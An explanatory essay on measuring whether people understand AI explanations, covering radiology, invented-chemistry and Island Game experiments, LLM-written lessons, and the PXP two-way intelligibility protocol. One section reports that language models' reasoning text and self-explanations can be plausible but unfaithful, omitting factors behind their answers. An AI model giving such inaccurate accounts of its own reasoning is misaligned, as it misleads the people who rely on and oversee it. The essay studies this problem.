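# Testing whether experts understand a machine's explanations

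## What would show that an expert has understood a machine's explanation?

Many AI systems that advise doctors, chemists or chess players give, for each case, a prediction, such as a diagnosis or a best move, and an explanation, which is the reason given for the prediction in words, rules, pictures or worked examples. The medical programs MYCIN and Internist-I could already give limited answers to the question "why" in the 1970s, as Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues (2020) note in *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays*. Giving an explanation does not ensure that readers understand it, and researchers have devised several ways to test whether they do. The tests measure different things, so an expert can pass one and fail another.

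Khincha and colleagues built a system for chest X-rays. Two neural networks estimate the probability of various findings from the image, including air-space opacification, a whitening of the lung where something has displaced the air. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no tests, uses these estimates to reach a verdict of Covid or not Covid. The written explanation puts the tests along the chain into words. For one image the verdict was "not Covid", and the explanation gave five reasons: a low probability of air-space opacification, a high probability of an enlarged heart, and low probabilities of emphysema, pneumothorax and fibrosis. In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) report a senior radiologist's objection that the explanation did not mention an air-space opacification in the right upper lobe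 that was consistent with Covid.

The radiologist disagreed, and plainly understood. To write that reply, the radiologist had to know what kind of thing can be a reason for the machine's verdict, see in the image the finding that was given a low probability in the first line, and recognize that it was evidence against the verdict. In the decision tree that Khincha and colleagues published, a probability of air-space opacification above one half is enough on its own for a verdict of Covid, so the objection was about a finding that would have changed the machine's conclusion. The reply doesn't show that the radiologist understood the rest of the explanation, because it doesn't mention the enlarged heart or the other three findings, and a reader who had skipped those lines could have written the same sentence.

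### Agreeing and understanding

Agreement and understanding can combine in four ways, and the radiologist's reply is an example of understanding without agreement. To see an example of both, suppose the same system classifies another X-ray as Covid because opacification is probable. A radiologist who answers "yes, in the left lower lobe, and without it I would not have said Covid" agrees with the classification and shows that they understand what it depends on.

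Experts can agree with a result without understanding it, as a recent large example from mathematics shows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish the result but do not explain the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes mathematicians scrambling to make sense of code that was not meant for human readers. They have excellent grounds for agreeing with the proof, but their agreement is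 no evidence that they can follow it.

In the 1970s, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in control of the rollers that press hot slabs into sheet, and kept human operators on hand to override it. Van Emden and Vellino recount in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that the operators could not understand how the line behaved under computer control, and were tempted to step in when it was running more accurately than they could have run it. So they learned to stand back, and then failed to step in when they were needed. They had gone from disagreeing with the computer without understanding it to agreeing with it without understanding it. A manager who counted overrides would have seen fewer of them and might have mistaken that for progress.

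An expert can also accept a machine's prediction but reject its explanation. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, imagine an expert who agrees with a model's output but adds that "this is not the right reason for it". Baskar and colleagues describe a "Lucky Machine" whose prediction matches the human's by chance while its explanation is gibberish. They also caution against reading too much into a refusal. If someone receives a mathematical proof, refutes it and ends the conversation, the refusal alone doesn't show whether they found a faulty step or got lost on the first page. The radiologist's disagreement is informative because it names a finding and a lobe.

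### The subject, the machine and the machine's errors

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person may understand: the subject itself, meaning what the right answer is; the machine, meaning what answer it will give; and the machine's errors, meaning the cases where those two answers differ. They collected 32 papers that had measured people's understanding in experiments, and every behavioural measure they knew of concerned one of these three.

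They illustrate the point with a plane and two boundary lines, but one measurement is enough. Suppose a hundred patients have blood readings from 1 to 100, one patient at each value, and those above 50 are ill. The machine classifies patients as ill only above 60, so it is right for 90 patients and wrong for the ten with readings from 51 to 60. A physician knows the true cutoff but has never seen the machine at work. A technician has studied the machine's explanations and knows its cutoff but knows no medicine. An inspector has learned from a file of complaints that the machine is wrong between 51 and 60 but does not know whether high readings are good or bad. The physician and the technician assume that the machine is correct because they have no reason to think otherwise. With the machine's answers hidden, the three score as follows.

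| | Right diagnoses (of 100) | Machine's answers predicted (of 100) | Machine's errors located (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Technician | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Inspector | about 50 | about 50 | 10 |

No column can replace another. The technician's 90 correct diagnoses could pass for respectable medical knowledge, but the technician got all of them by copying a machine that is right nine times in ten.

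Showing everyone the machine's answer for each patient changes the scores and what the experiment measures. Predicting the machine becomes trivial. The physician catches all ten errors by comparing the machine's answers with the true ones. The inspector gets every patient right by reversing the machine's answers inside the bad range, while still knowing no medicine. Only the technician gains nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that when there are two possible answers and the machine's answer is visible, spotting an error is equivalent to knowing the right answer.

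Chen and colleagues have a more extreme version of the technician: an alien who knows no human language and must sort texts by topic. If the machine's explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the machine files texts with that string under sports, and can predict it accordingly. What sport is, and when the machine has misfiled something, the alien still cannot tell. (The example accompanies a theorem about what explanations can do for people who know nothing of the subject.)

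The kind of understanding that matters depends on the person's job. A doctor mostly wants the right diagnosis. An auditor who must decide whether a lending program obeys the law needs to know what the program does and where it fails, and a developer hunting for bugs cares most about the errors. The radiologist's reply showed knowledge of the subject and caught what looks like an error, but it doesn't show whether the radiologist could have predicted the machine's output for the next X-ray.

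### Explanations that are easy to follow and wrong about the machine

An explanation can be clear and still misrepresent how the machine reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the machine's actual reasoning. They give the example of a system with an extra component, trained on reasons that people had written, that writes a reason for each decision. The component gets good at producing reasons that people find reasonable, but nothing guarantees that its text has anything to do with the decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and describe a judge who reads a forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached reason is the machine's own.

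The X-ray explanation falls in between. It follows the path through the decision tree, so it reports the last stage of the machine's reasoning, but it doesn't show why the neural network rated opacification improbable, which the radiologist would have wanted to know. For simplicity, Khincha and colleagues also left out of the text when a value was missing, although they acknowledge that missing values can help the tree to predict. A reader could therefore understand the whole explanation and still not know some of the machine's grounds for its prediction.

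The gap is harder to see with large language models because their explanations are fluent prose. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning text a model writes before its answer can validly lead to that answer without being the computation that produced it, and can omit factors that influenced the result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's explanations of its own wrong answers persuasive. People's explanations of their own choices can be similarly unreliable. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

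Such explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations that language models gave of their own answers helped, on average, to predict the models' behaviour, though the predictors were other models, not people. However, about 15 per cent of the explanations from two small models, and about 7 per cent of those from leading models, led every predictor to the wrong answer. Faithful explanations are also hard to identify. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect measures that rest on differing assumptions.

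Suppose a chemist can restate a machine's explanation and apply it to new molecules, but wrongly predicts the machine's outputs for them. The chemist may have fully understood an explanation that was false. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, holds that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to its reader and effectively communicated. The chemist's wrong prediction does not show which of these qualities the explanation lacked.

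### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, was already worried in the 1970s about machines that gave correct answers that were useless to the people working with them. His favourite example came from chess. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the best move for every position in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, and stored the results in a table of about four million entries. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win in theory, and masters usually do so against human opponents. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win against the table's defence and failed repeatedly. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but the table contained only moves.

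Van Emden and Vellino point out that anyone could use a printed version of Thompson's table like a telephone directory, looking up the position and copying the move, but no entry hints at why the move is good. If a program contains only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end, a person can easily check that it is correct but could never carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few moves and countermoves. A person can both understand and carry out programs that break the endgame into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. In a 1982 paper, Michie called this overlap the human window, meaning the range of representations that a human mind can take in and use.

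In 1988 he turned the idea into a classification of machine learning, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates. A weak system predicts better as it receives more data, and may be very accurate. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong system must also teach what it has learned to a human, who then performs better than a human who has studied the training data alone.

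The step from strong to ultra-strong is important because the ultra-strong criterion concerns the effect on the reader, while the strong criterion concerns only the form of the machine's output. Form guarantees little. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is entirely symbolic but lies far outside the human window. The ultra-strong criterion's comparison with the training data also matters, since people learn from examples anyway and an explanation deserves credit only for what it adds. Baskar and colleagues observe that Michie considered communication only from machine to human, with no counterpart for a machine that has to understand an expert, and that he proposed no way of measuring whether the human had understood.

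### The tests in use

Researchers have since filled these gaps in several ways. Performance tests apply the ultra-strong criterion by scoring people on new cases after they have studied an explanation. Muggleton and colleagues modelled theirs on reading-comprehension tests for schoolchildren. Baskar and colleagues instead score the messages that expert and machine exchange, labelling each reply by how its sender responded to the other's prediction and explanation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the machine's answer to a new case. Error-detection tests measure whether people reject the machine's answer or its reasons when these are wrong, and some experimenters plant the errors. Self-report takes the least effort. Khincha and colleagues asked their radiologist to mark each explanation as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, which records the radiologist's opinion of the explanation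 but doesn't show whether the radiologist could use it.

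## Do people perform better after studying the explanation?

To make Michie's ultra-strong criterion measurable, Muggleton and colleagues defined a comprehension score as the mean accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying an explanation that they can no longer see. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then quantified Michie's comparison with unaided learners by subtracting the unaided learners' score from the score of people who had studied the explanation. Stephen Muggleton and Ute Schmid co-wrote all four papers described below, so the results come from one school of research.

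### The comprehension score and the explanatory effect

One group of people studies a set of examples alone, and its mean accuracy on new cases is C_h. A similar group from the same population studies an explanation of what a machine learned from those examples, and its mean accuracy is C_ex. The explanatory effect, E_ex, is the difference between the two for that task, that population and that set of examples:

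E_ex = C_ex − C_h

Suppose the task is to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Four people study labelled examples and then get 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of ten new mushrooms right, a mean accuracy of 0.55. Four others study the machine's explanation and get 7, 8, 8 and 9 right, a comprehension score of 0.80. The explanatory effect is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. If the first four had instead scored 8, 8, 9 and 9, their mean would have been 0.85 and the effect −0.05, although the readers of the explanation did exactly as well as before. Ai and colleagues call an explanation beneficial when the effect is above zero and harmful when it is below. (A gap of two answers in forty could easily be luck, so an experimenter would report no effect in the second case.)

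The comparison group accounts for what people knew beforehand, as well as what they learn from examples without the explanation. Some readers may have picked mushrooms since childhood, but if people are assigned to groups at random, earlier knowledge raises both groups' average scores about equally and cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. This works only while people in the comparison group still have something to learn.

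Removing the explanation before the test makes people work from what they took in. With the text in view, they could look up each case, as a chess player could with Thompson's printed table, and the score would show only that they can follow instructions. But without the text, the score also depends on memory. Someone who followed every line and then forgot one condition gets the same low score as someone who never understood the explanation.

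Experimenters have not always kept to this rule. In the first of two experiments, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück short logic programs about family relations, and showed them the program again on the page with the questions. The programs defined relations such as "grandparent" and "ancestor" but labelled them only "p", and the students had to say what "p" meant. Those who recognized "ancestor" answered 5.75 of seven questions correctly on average, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Perhaps connecting a program to a familiar idea makes it easier to use, but Muggleton and colleagues concede that working out the answers may also have helped students find the name.

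### An invented chemistry

The second experiment was the first to show an ultra-strong effect. Muggleton and colleagues needed a rule that people could not easily find, so they disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry. A grandparent is the mother or father of someone's mother or father. Similarly, a pair of substances counted as "exothermic" if one led to the other in two steps, each of which could be either of two kinds. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, found the four rules needed to define this relation.

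The participants were 43 undergraduates who knew some logic and could program in Prolog, the language of the rules. Twenty-two first saw only the examples and were asked to state the rule. Thirteen attempted it and one succeeded. This group then answered seven questions about new cases, read Metagol's rules, and answered seven more questions of the same kind. The other 21 did an unrelated task, then went straight to the rules.

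Excluding the student who had found the rule, the first group averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven from the examples and 5.24 after reading the rules, a gain far too large to attribute to chance. The students who received the rules at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. The explanatory effect compares the separate groups, so it is the second group's score minus the first group's score from the examples, 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions, or about 0.37 of the test. The excluded student got full marks both times, so including that student would raise the baseline to about 2.0 and lower the effect to about 0.33.

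The effect is large, but the baseline of 1.76 is oddly low. Five of the seven questions were about whether a relation held between two given objects, and random guessing would get an average of 2.5 of those right. The students probably declined to answer when they were unsure, since the questionnaire in the first experiment had accepted "don't know". Some of the gain may therefore have come from students being more willing to answer. Muggleton and colleagues also don't state whether students could see the rules during this test. If so, the experiment shows that students could apply the machine's rules, but not that they had learned them.

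### The Island Game

Until then, nobody in this line of work had asked whether a correct explanation could make people perform worse. Ai and colleagues tested this on noughts and crosses, for which their program MIPlain had learned a winning strategy. They ran three trials, with undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and workers recruited online, and found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game and had little room to improve, while the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

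So the experimenters disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. It has three islands with three territories each, and every territory holds one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond exactly to the nine squares of noughts and crosses, but few people notice, so most start out playing badly.

Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions, five each that could be won in one, two and three moves. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and learning which was right. Half the participants also received an explanation in words and pictures of why the right move worked and the other did not. The explanations used the idea of a pair, which is two of the three territories in a winning set, with the third still free. Everyone then repeated the original 15 positions,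 rotated and flipped. Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose first scores were close to the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

| Win in | What the machine's rule advises | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Complete a winning set | None detected |
| Two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better play (p = .028) |
| Three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, then make two pairs | Worse play (p = .005) |

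The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The advice for three-move wins was correct, but people who received it played those positions worse than before. Ai and colleagues think the players remembered only part of the strategy and acted on that part.

They had predicted a pattern like this from what they call a cognitive window, an attempt to give Michie's human window measurable edges. It has two bounds. The first concerns how much there is to learn. MIPlain builds each rule by choosing one of m templates and filling up to 1 + j slots with any of p basic concepts, which allows m × p^(1+j) different rules. A strategy of n rules is therefore one of

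B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)

possible strategies. If n is the largest number of rules that a group of people can take in, B is the largest space of strategies they can search, and the conjecture is that an explanation drawn from a larger space does harm. In the Island Game m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so there were 32 possible rules. The online participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of two rules, or 1,024 strategies. A small group of students in Bamberg seemed to manage four, or about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full, and by the same formula that is one strategy among some 34 billion.

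The second bound is on the mental effort of applying the explanation. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step, so a noughts-and-crosses position counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square. They add these up over all the steps and compare the total with the total for solving the problem from the bare rules of the game. An explanation that doesn't reduce the effort should bring no benefit. A beginner would "complete a winning set" without being told to, which fits the lack of any effect for one-move wins. Counting pairs spares the player from looking ahead, so it saves effort in the longer problems. The two-move explanation meets both conditions. The three-move explanation also saves effort, but there is too much of it to learn.

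The theory fits the three results neatly, but the fit may be weaker evidence than it seems. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same experiments they used the limits to explain, and three kinds of problem give the theory little to fit. In the Bamberg group, only two people without explanations could be compared with seven who had them. However, people played worse after receiving a true explanation in plain language with pictures, and this finding is more useful than the theory and does not depend on it.

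The written descriptions also show that people can perform better without being able to say why. In the online groups that were asked to describe their moves, 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move wins were of high quality among people who had received explanations, compared with 1 of 33 among people who had not. The explanations had improved play on these same positions, so a test that relied on people's descriptions would have missed most of the benefit. But the experimenters preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves, which makes the descriptions look worse than they would have been overall.

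### The order of teaching

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, teaching the parts of a strategy first should help. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with merge sort, which repeatedly combines short ordered lists into longer ones. Participants sorted fruits by weight without seeing the weights, comparing two fruits at a time on a balance. In one part of the training they merged two ordered rows, and in another they sorted a jumbled row.

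The experiment independently varied whether people learned merging or sorting first and whether explanations accompanied the merging lessons. Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were close to the average, in three groups of 20 and one of 19. They scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one, because marking a row of up to ten fruits as simply right or wrong would have been too crude.

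People who learned merging first were better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = .001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task, and they did not increase the benefit of learning merging first. Ai and colleagues had expected no effect on merging, because the machine's rules for it were already the simplest solution available and so, by the second bound, explaining them would save no effort. They had hoped that the explanations would help with sorting. With about 20 people in a group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The advantage of learning merging first may also be due to recency. Everyone took the sorting test last, so those who had learned merging first had just practised sorting, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are hard to exclude.

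The explanations may have changed how people sorted. Ai and colleagues compared each person's sequence of weighings with those of 24 sorting programs. Among people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient method that splits the problem into parts, rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9. In the group with explanations, the quicksort-like answers scored higher than the rest (0.83 against 0.73). These results are suggestive at best, because Ai and colleagues looked at many methods in each group and reported the ones that stood out most. Still, two groups with similar average scores can be using different methods.

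### Explanations written by language models

In all of these experiments, people helped turn the machine's rules into teaching material, which takes expert work for every new subject. Language models could do this automatically. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) built a system to do so and tested it on people in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy*.

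The task was to find the one broken gate in a circuit. Connecting extra power at a chosen point shows whether the break lies before or after that point, so the best first test divides the gates that could be broken as evenly as possible. With eight such gates, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a two and six split yields about 0.81 bits. Participants chose the first test from a list, and their score was the information it would yield as a share of the most available in that problem. They then faced two disguised versions of the same problem, a blocked system of water pipes and a search for a number in an ordered list, which tested whether they could apply the strategy elsewhere.

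A rule-learning program learned the strategy from single circuits. Two language models trained on computer code translated its rules into English, and a third model combined their accounts into one explanation. Three models then rated the results from 1 to 10. People read the highest-rated quarter of the explanations and picked one for each of the three lessons. They chose the highest-rated text for the first lesson, but for the second they had to reject other high-scoring texts that ignored the structure of the circuit.

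The experimenters recruited 150 people online and excluded six for taking too long. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also received the model-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations by human experts instead. In the analysis Ai and colleagues had planned in advance, the three groups did not differ significantly in any domain (p = .32 for the circuits, .85 for the pipes and .41 for the lists), so neither kind of explanation had a demonstrable effect on people in general.

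They then looked at the 56 people who had scored well on their first test problem. Among these, people with expert-written explanations did better on circuits than people with none, by 1.08 standard deviations (p = .046), and better than people with model-written explanations, by 0.97 (p = .038). People with model-written explanations did no better than people with none. Only the comparison between the two groups with explanations isolates the effect of the text, because both saw extra highlighting in their feedback that the group without explanations did not.

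These subgroup results are exploratory, as Ai and colleagues say, and there are good reasons to treat them as something to test in another experiment. The 56 people were split into three groups of around twenty. The first test problem also seems to have come after the lessons, so the "initial" score that defined the subgroup may already have reflected the explanations. Ai and colleagues did check that the three conditions were balanced between high and low scorers, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They also divided people by reading time and problems by difficulty, and found further advantages for the expert texts, but each new division adds another chance of finding a difference by accident.

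Explanations chosen largely for their high ratings gave no measurable help in the trial. The judges had rated the system's explanations above the hand-written templates from the Island Game and merge sort experiments and, for the circuits, above what a model wrote when prompted directly. However, these ratings don't directly compare the texts used in the trial. The judges used the experts' circuit explanations as reference answers instead of scoring them as competitors, and nobody taught people the Island Game from the model-written version.

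The two versions of the third lesson suggest why. The expert's version, in 38 words, tells the reader to compare the sizes of the two groups that each test would produce and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The model's version has more than 300 words. It introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", explains how to apply them in five steps, and gives several reasons why a balanced division is best. The judges' instructions listed depth, creativity and level of detail among the qualities to reward, but a reader who has to remember the strategy once the explanation is gone would want less of all three. Ai and colleagues likewise relate their result to the earlier finding that explanations stop helping when they require more effort than the task.

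The judges could also miss plain errors. One explanation was based on the assumption that the gates before and after a test point always form the two groups, which is false when a circuit has branches. The three judges gave it 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. The writers and judges were all models from early 2025 or before, so current models may well write better lessons, especially if asked to be brief. But a high rating from another model would be weak evidence that the lessons were better.

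### Learners who did not know the answer

None of the participants in these experiments was an expert in the task. The experimenters ensured this by inventing a chemistry, disguising noughts and crosses, hiding the weights of the fruits and recruiting members of the public to test circuits. The subtraction requires a comparison group that does not already know the answer, and the measure stopped working when participants did. The adults who knew noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and the student who worked out the invented chemistry alone scored seven out of seven both before and after reading the rules. Similarly, a senior radiologist can usually read a chest X-ray correctly before seeing an explanation of it.

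## How are one-way and two-way intelligibility defined?

A radiologist who can already read an X-ray has little room to improve, so a gain in performance is a poor test of whether the radiologist understood the machine. In *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) proposed inferring understanding from the expert's replies to the machine. Baskar and colleagues turned this idea into a formal protocol, published in *Machine Learning* in 2025. The protocol also covers whether the machine understands the expert, which Michie left out.

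### Why one explanation is not enough

Srinivasan and colleagues complained that most explanation was "one-shot", meaning that the machine gives reasons barely adapted to the reader and does nothing if the reader finds a fault. They compared this to a car that displays its speed in furlongs per fortnight and ignores the brakes. In the X-ray system, too, the radiologist could point out a missed opacification, but the system could not use the correction and would make the same mistake on the next similar image.

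PEIRS, an older program that interpreted laboratory reports in the early 1990s, did better. It showed a pathologist the rules behind each conclusion and turned the pathologist's objections into new rules. But it could not form its own hypotheses, so it could not suggest anything to a pathologist who was unsure. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a system in which either side could learn from the other, for problems to which neither has the complete answer. This requires repeated exchange, and each side must be able to use what the other sends.

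In the paper's example of a machine using information from a human, the machine has to predict which of two kinds a new point in a scatter will be. It can do little better than guess from the coordinates alone. A geographer then supplies a map of the coastlines, all the points of one kind turn out to be ports, and the machine's accuracy rises to 100 per cent. This improvement is the evidence that the geographer's information was intelligible to the machine.

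### The six axioms

Srinivasan and colleagues began with two axioms, or rules for inferring intelligibility, and then extended them to four. *A Protocol for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Learn and Explain* (2023), an early version of the formal model, has six axioms, which Baskar and colleagues kept.

| Axiom | The human's explanation is intelligible to the machine if | The machine's explanation is intelligible to the human if |
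|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | the machine ratifies it | the human ratifies it |
| Refutation | the machine refutes it | the human refutes it |
| Performance | it improves the machine's performance | it improves the human's performance |

The performance axiom for humans is close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Each axiom gives only a sufficient condition, so a reader may understand an explanation perfectly and do none of the three things, perhaps because the explanation contained nothing new.

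Srinivasan and colleagues treat refuting an explanation as evidence that it was already intelligible, not as what makes it intelligible. Similarly, answering in Portuguese is evidence that the speaker already knew some Portuguese. This is their reply to the objection that the axioms are circular because a person presumably has to understand an explanation before refuting it. The inference is sound as long as nobody can refute an explanation without understanding it, which depends on what a refutation has to contain.

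### The protocol, step by step

The protocol is called PXP, and a session usually concerns one case. Suppose the machine goes first.

1. The machine sends its prediction and explanation with the tag INIT.
2. The human works out a prediction and an explanation of their own for the same case.
3. The human makes two comparisons: whether the predictions match, and whether the explanations agree.
4. If exactly one comparison fails, the human tries to learn from the message, and checks whether a changed view would pass both.
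5. The human replies with a tag and their current prediction and explanation. The machine then goes through the same steps.

Either party can end the session by sending TERM. The two comparisons determine the other tags:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | RATIFY | REVISE if learning leads to full agreement, otherwise REFUTE |
| **Predictions differ** | REVISE if learning leads to full agreement, otherwise REFUTE | REJECT |

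The bottom left cell applies when, for example, two doctors agree that a patch in the left lung is what matters but disagree about whether it means Covid or a bacterial infection. A doctor then sends REVISE if they accept the other's diagnosis and REFUTE if they don't.

These definitions depend on both parties comparing predictions and explanations in the same way. Baskar and colleagues call two parties compatible if their comparisons give the same results for all the predictions and explanations in the session. For example, a radiologist and a machine must agree on whether "whitening at the base of the left lung" and "opacification in the left lower lobe" are the same reason. This is a strong assumption about an expert and a machine that have not worked together before. Formal tests can check whether two logical rules are equivalent, but deciding whether two passages of English agree may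 require a trained model. Baskar and colleagues suggest that the parties could establish common ground in a preliminary phase, but their paper does not model that phase.

Compatible parties can still go on forever, each refuting the other's last refutation. A modified protocol, PXP(k), allows each type of repetition at most k times. Counting through the permitted replies gives a maximum session length of 3k + 5 messages for compatible parties, or 11 if k is 2. Incompatible parties can go round in larger loops, so no such limit holds for them. A stalemate under the modified protocol ends with TERM, which is not itself a verdict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a person reviewing a language model's claim. The reviewer has a fixed number of rounds, requests for clarification use them up, and running out counts as rejection. That makes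 sense for deciding whether to rely on a claim, but a reviewer who runs out of rounds may still have understood it.

### The definitions

A session is one-way intelligible for a party if that party sends RATIFY or REVISE at least once and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if it is one-way intelligible for both parties. "One-way intelligible for the radiologist" refers to the tags the radiologist sent, and is meant to show that the machine's messages made sense to the radiologist.

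The 2023 version was less strict. A party needed only one RATIFY, REVISE or REFUTE for one-way intelligibility, even if it also sent a REJECT. A session that met this condition for both parties had "weak" two-way intelligibility, which was "strong" if neither sent a REJECT. Baskar and colleagues dropped this distinction, made the absence of REJECT a requirement for each party, and stopped counting REFUTE towards intelligibility.

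They illustrate the definitions with five imaginary machines. In the sequences below, m marks the machine's messages and h the human's.

| Machine | What happens | Tags | Intelligible for the human? | Intelligible for the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | Its prediction is right by chance and its explanation is gibberish | INIT (m), REFUTE (h), TERM (h) | No | No |
| Obdurate | It never changes its view | INIT (m), REFUTE (h), REFUTE (m), and so on until TERM (h) | No | No |
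| Compliant | It adopts the human's view | INIT (m), REFUTE (h), REVISE (m), RATIFY (h), TERM (h) | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful | The human adopts its view | INIT (m), REVISE (h), RATIFY (m), TERM (h) | Yes | Yes |
| Incomprehensible | The human can make nothing of its prediction or its explanation | INIT (m), REJECT (h), TERM (h) | No | No |

Baskar and colleagues also give longer versions. In one, the lucky machine keeps revising but still produces nonsense, so REFUTE from the human alternates with REVISE from the machine. They class this session as intelligible for the machine but not for the human, although their own rules make it impossible. A party sends REVISE only when its new view fully agrees with the message it has just received, and a compatible partner must find the same agreement. They prove in an appendix that the only possible replies to REVISE are therefore RATIFY and TERM. Their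 longer sequences for the compliant and helpful machines break the same rule, since in each a REFUTE follows a REVISE.

The longer sequences make sense if REVISE has a looser meaning. It acquired one in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024), which describes a working version for people and language models. In this version, a party that still disagrees sends REVISE if it has changed its previous answer in any way, even if the change doesn't bring it closer to the other party. Neither party can send REJECT until a set number of messages have passed, and every session stops after ten. A machine that replaces one nonsensical answer with another can therefore count as having found the expert's replies intelligible.

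### Strong and ultra-strong intelligibility

Both groups borrowed Michie's terms "strong" and "ultra-strong" but apply them to different things. Baskar and colleagues use them to describe a machine's whole record with a particular human. The machine is strongly intelligible for the human if every session between them is one-way intelligible for the human. It is ultra-strongly intelligible if it is strongly intelligible and the human sends REVISE in at least one session.

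Mestha and colleagues apply the terms "strongly intelligible" and "ultra-strongly intelligible" to a single session, for either party. A session is strongly intelligible for a party if all of that party's replies are RATIFY or REVISE, so a single REFUTE rules it out. It is also ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one of those replies is REVISE.

Suppose a doctor has two sessions with a machine, one following the compliant pattern and the other the helpful pattern. Under Baskar and colleagues' definition, the machine is ultra-strongly intelligible for the doctor, because both sessions pass and the doctor revises in one of them. Under Mestha and colleagues' definition, the compliant session is ultra-strongly intelligible for the machine but not even strongly intelligible for the doctor, because the doctor refutes once. Only the helpful session is ultra-strongly intelligible for the doctor.

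Even that session could not occur if a program chose the tags by Mestha and colleagues' published procedure. The reply to the opening message can never be REVISE, because the party that sends it has no earlier answer of its own to have changed. (The chemists who took part in the study chose their own tags, so this did not bind them.)

Neither version includes Michie's actual requirement of better performance. The human has only to change their mind.

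### What a refutation shows

The radiologist who objected to the missing opacification refuted the machine's explanation. The explanation was therefore intelligible to the radiologist under the refutation axiom, as Baskar and colleagues say. But the session was not one-way intelligible for the radiologist under their definition, because it consisted of INIT, REFUTE and TERM.

Of the 30 X-rays, Srinivasan and colleagues inferred that the machine's explanation was intelligible in the 13 cases where the radiologist had found fault with it, and drew no conclusion about the other 17. Under the later definition, the explanation counts as intelligible only in those 17 cases.

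Baskar and colleagues had a good reason for the change, since the tag is the same whether the reader of a proof found a false step or could not follow the argument. I think the problem begins with the comparison of explanations, which can only come out as true or false. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis but cannot follow the reasons has no tag for "I don't understand", and has to treat the explanations as disagreeing. The protocol also labels the machine's answer REFUTE when the doctor opens a session by asking for its diagnosis, even though nobody disagrees.

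Baskar and colleagues warn that the REFUTE tag alone cannot establish that a party understands the other's reasoning but finds it wrong or insufficient. *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey by Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) of protocols for communication between AI agents, interprets the tag this way, which is the natural meaning of the word.

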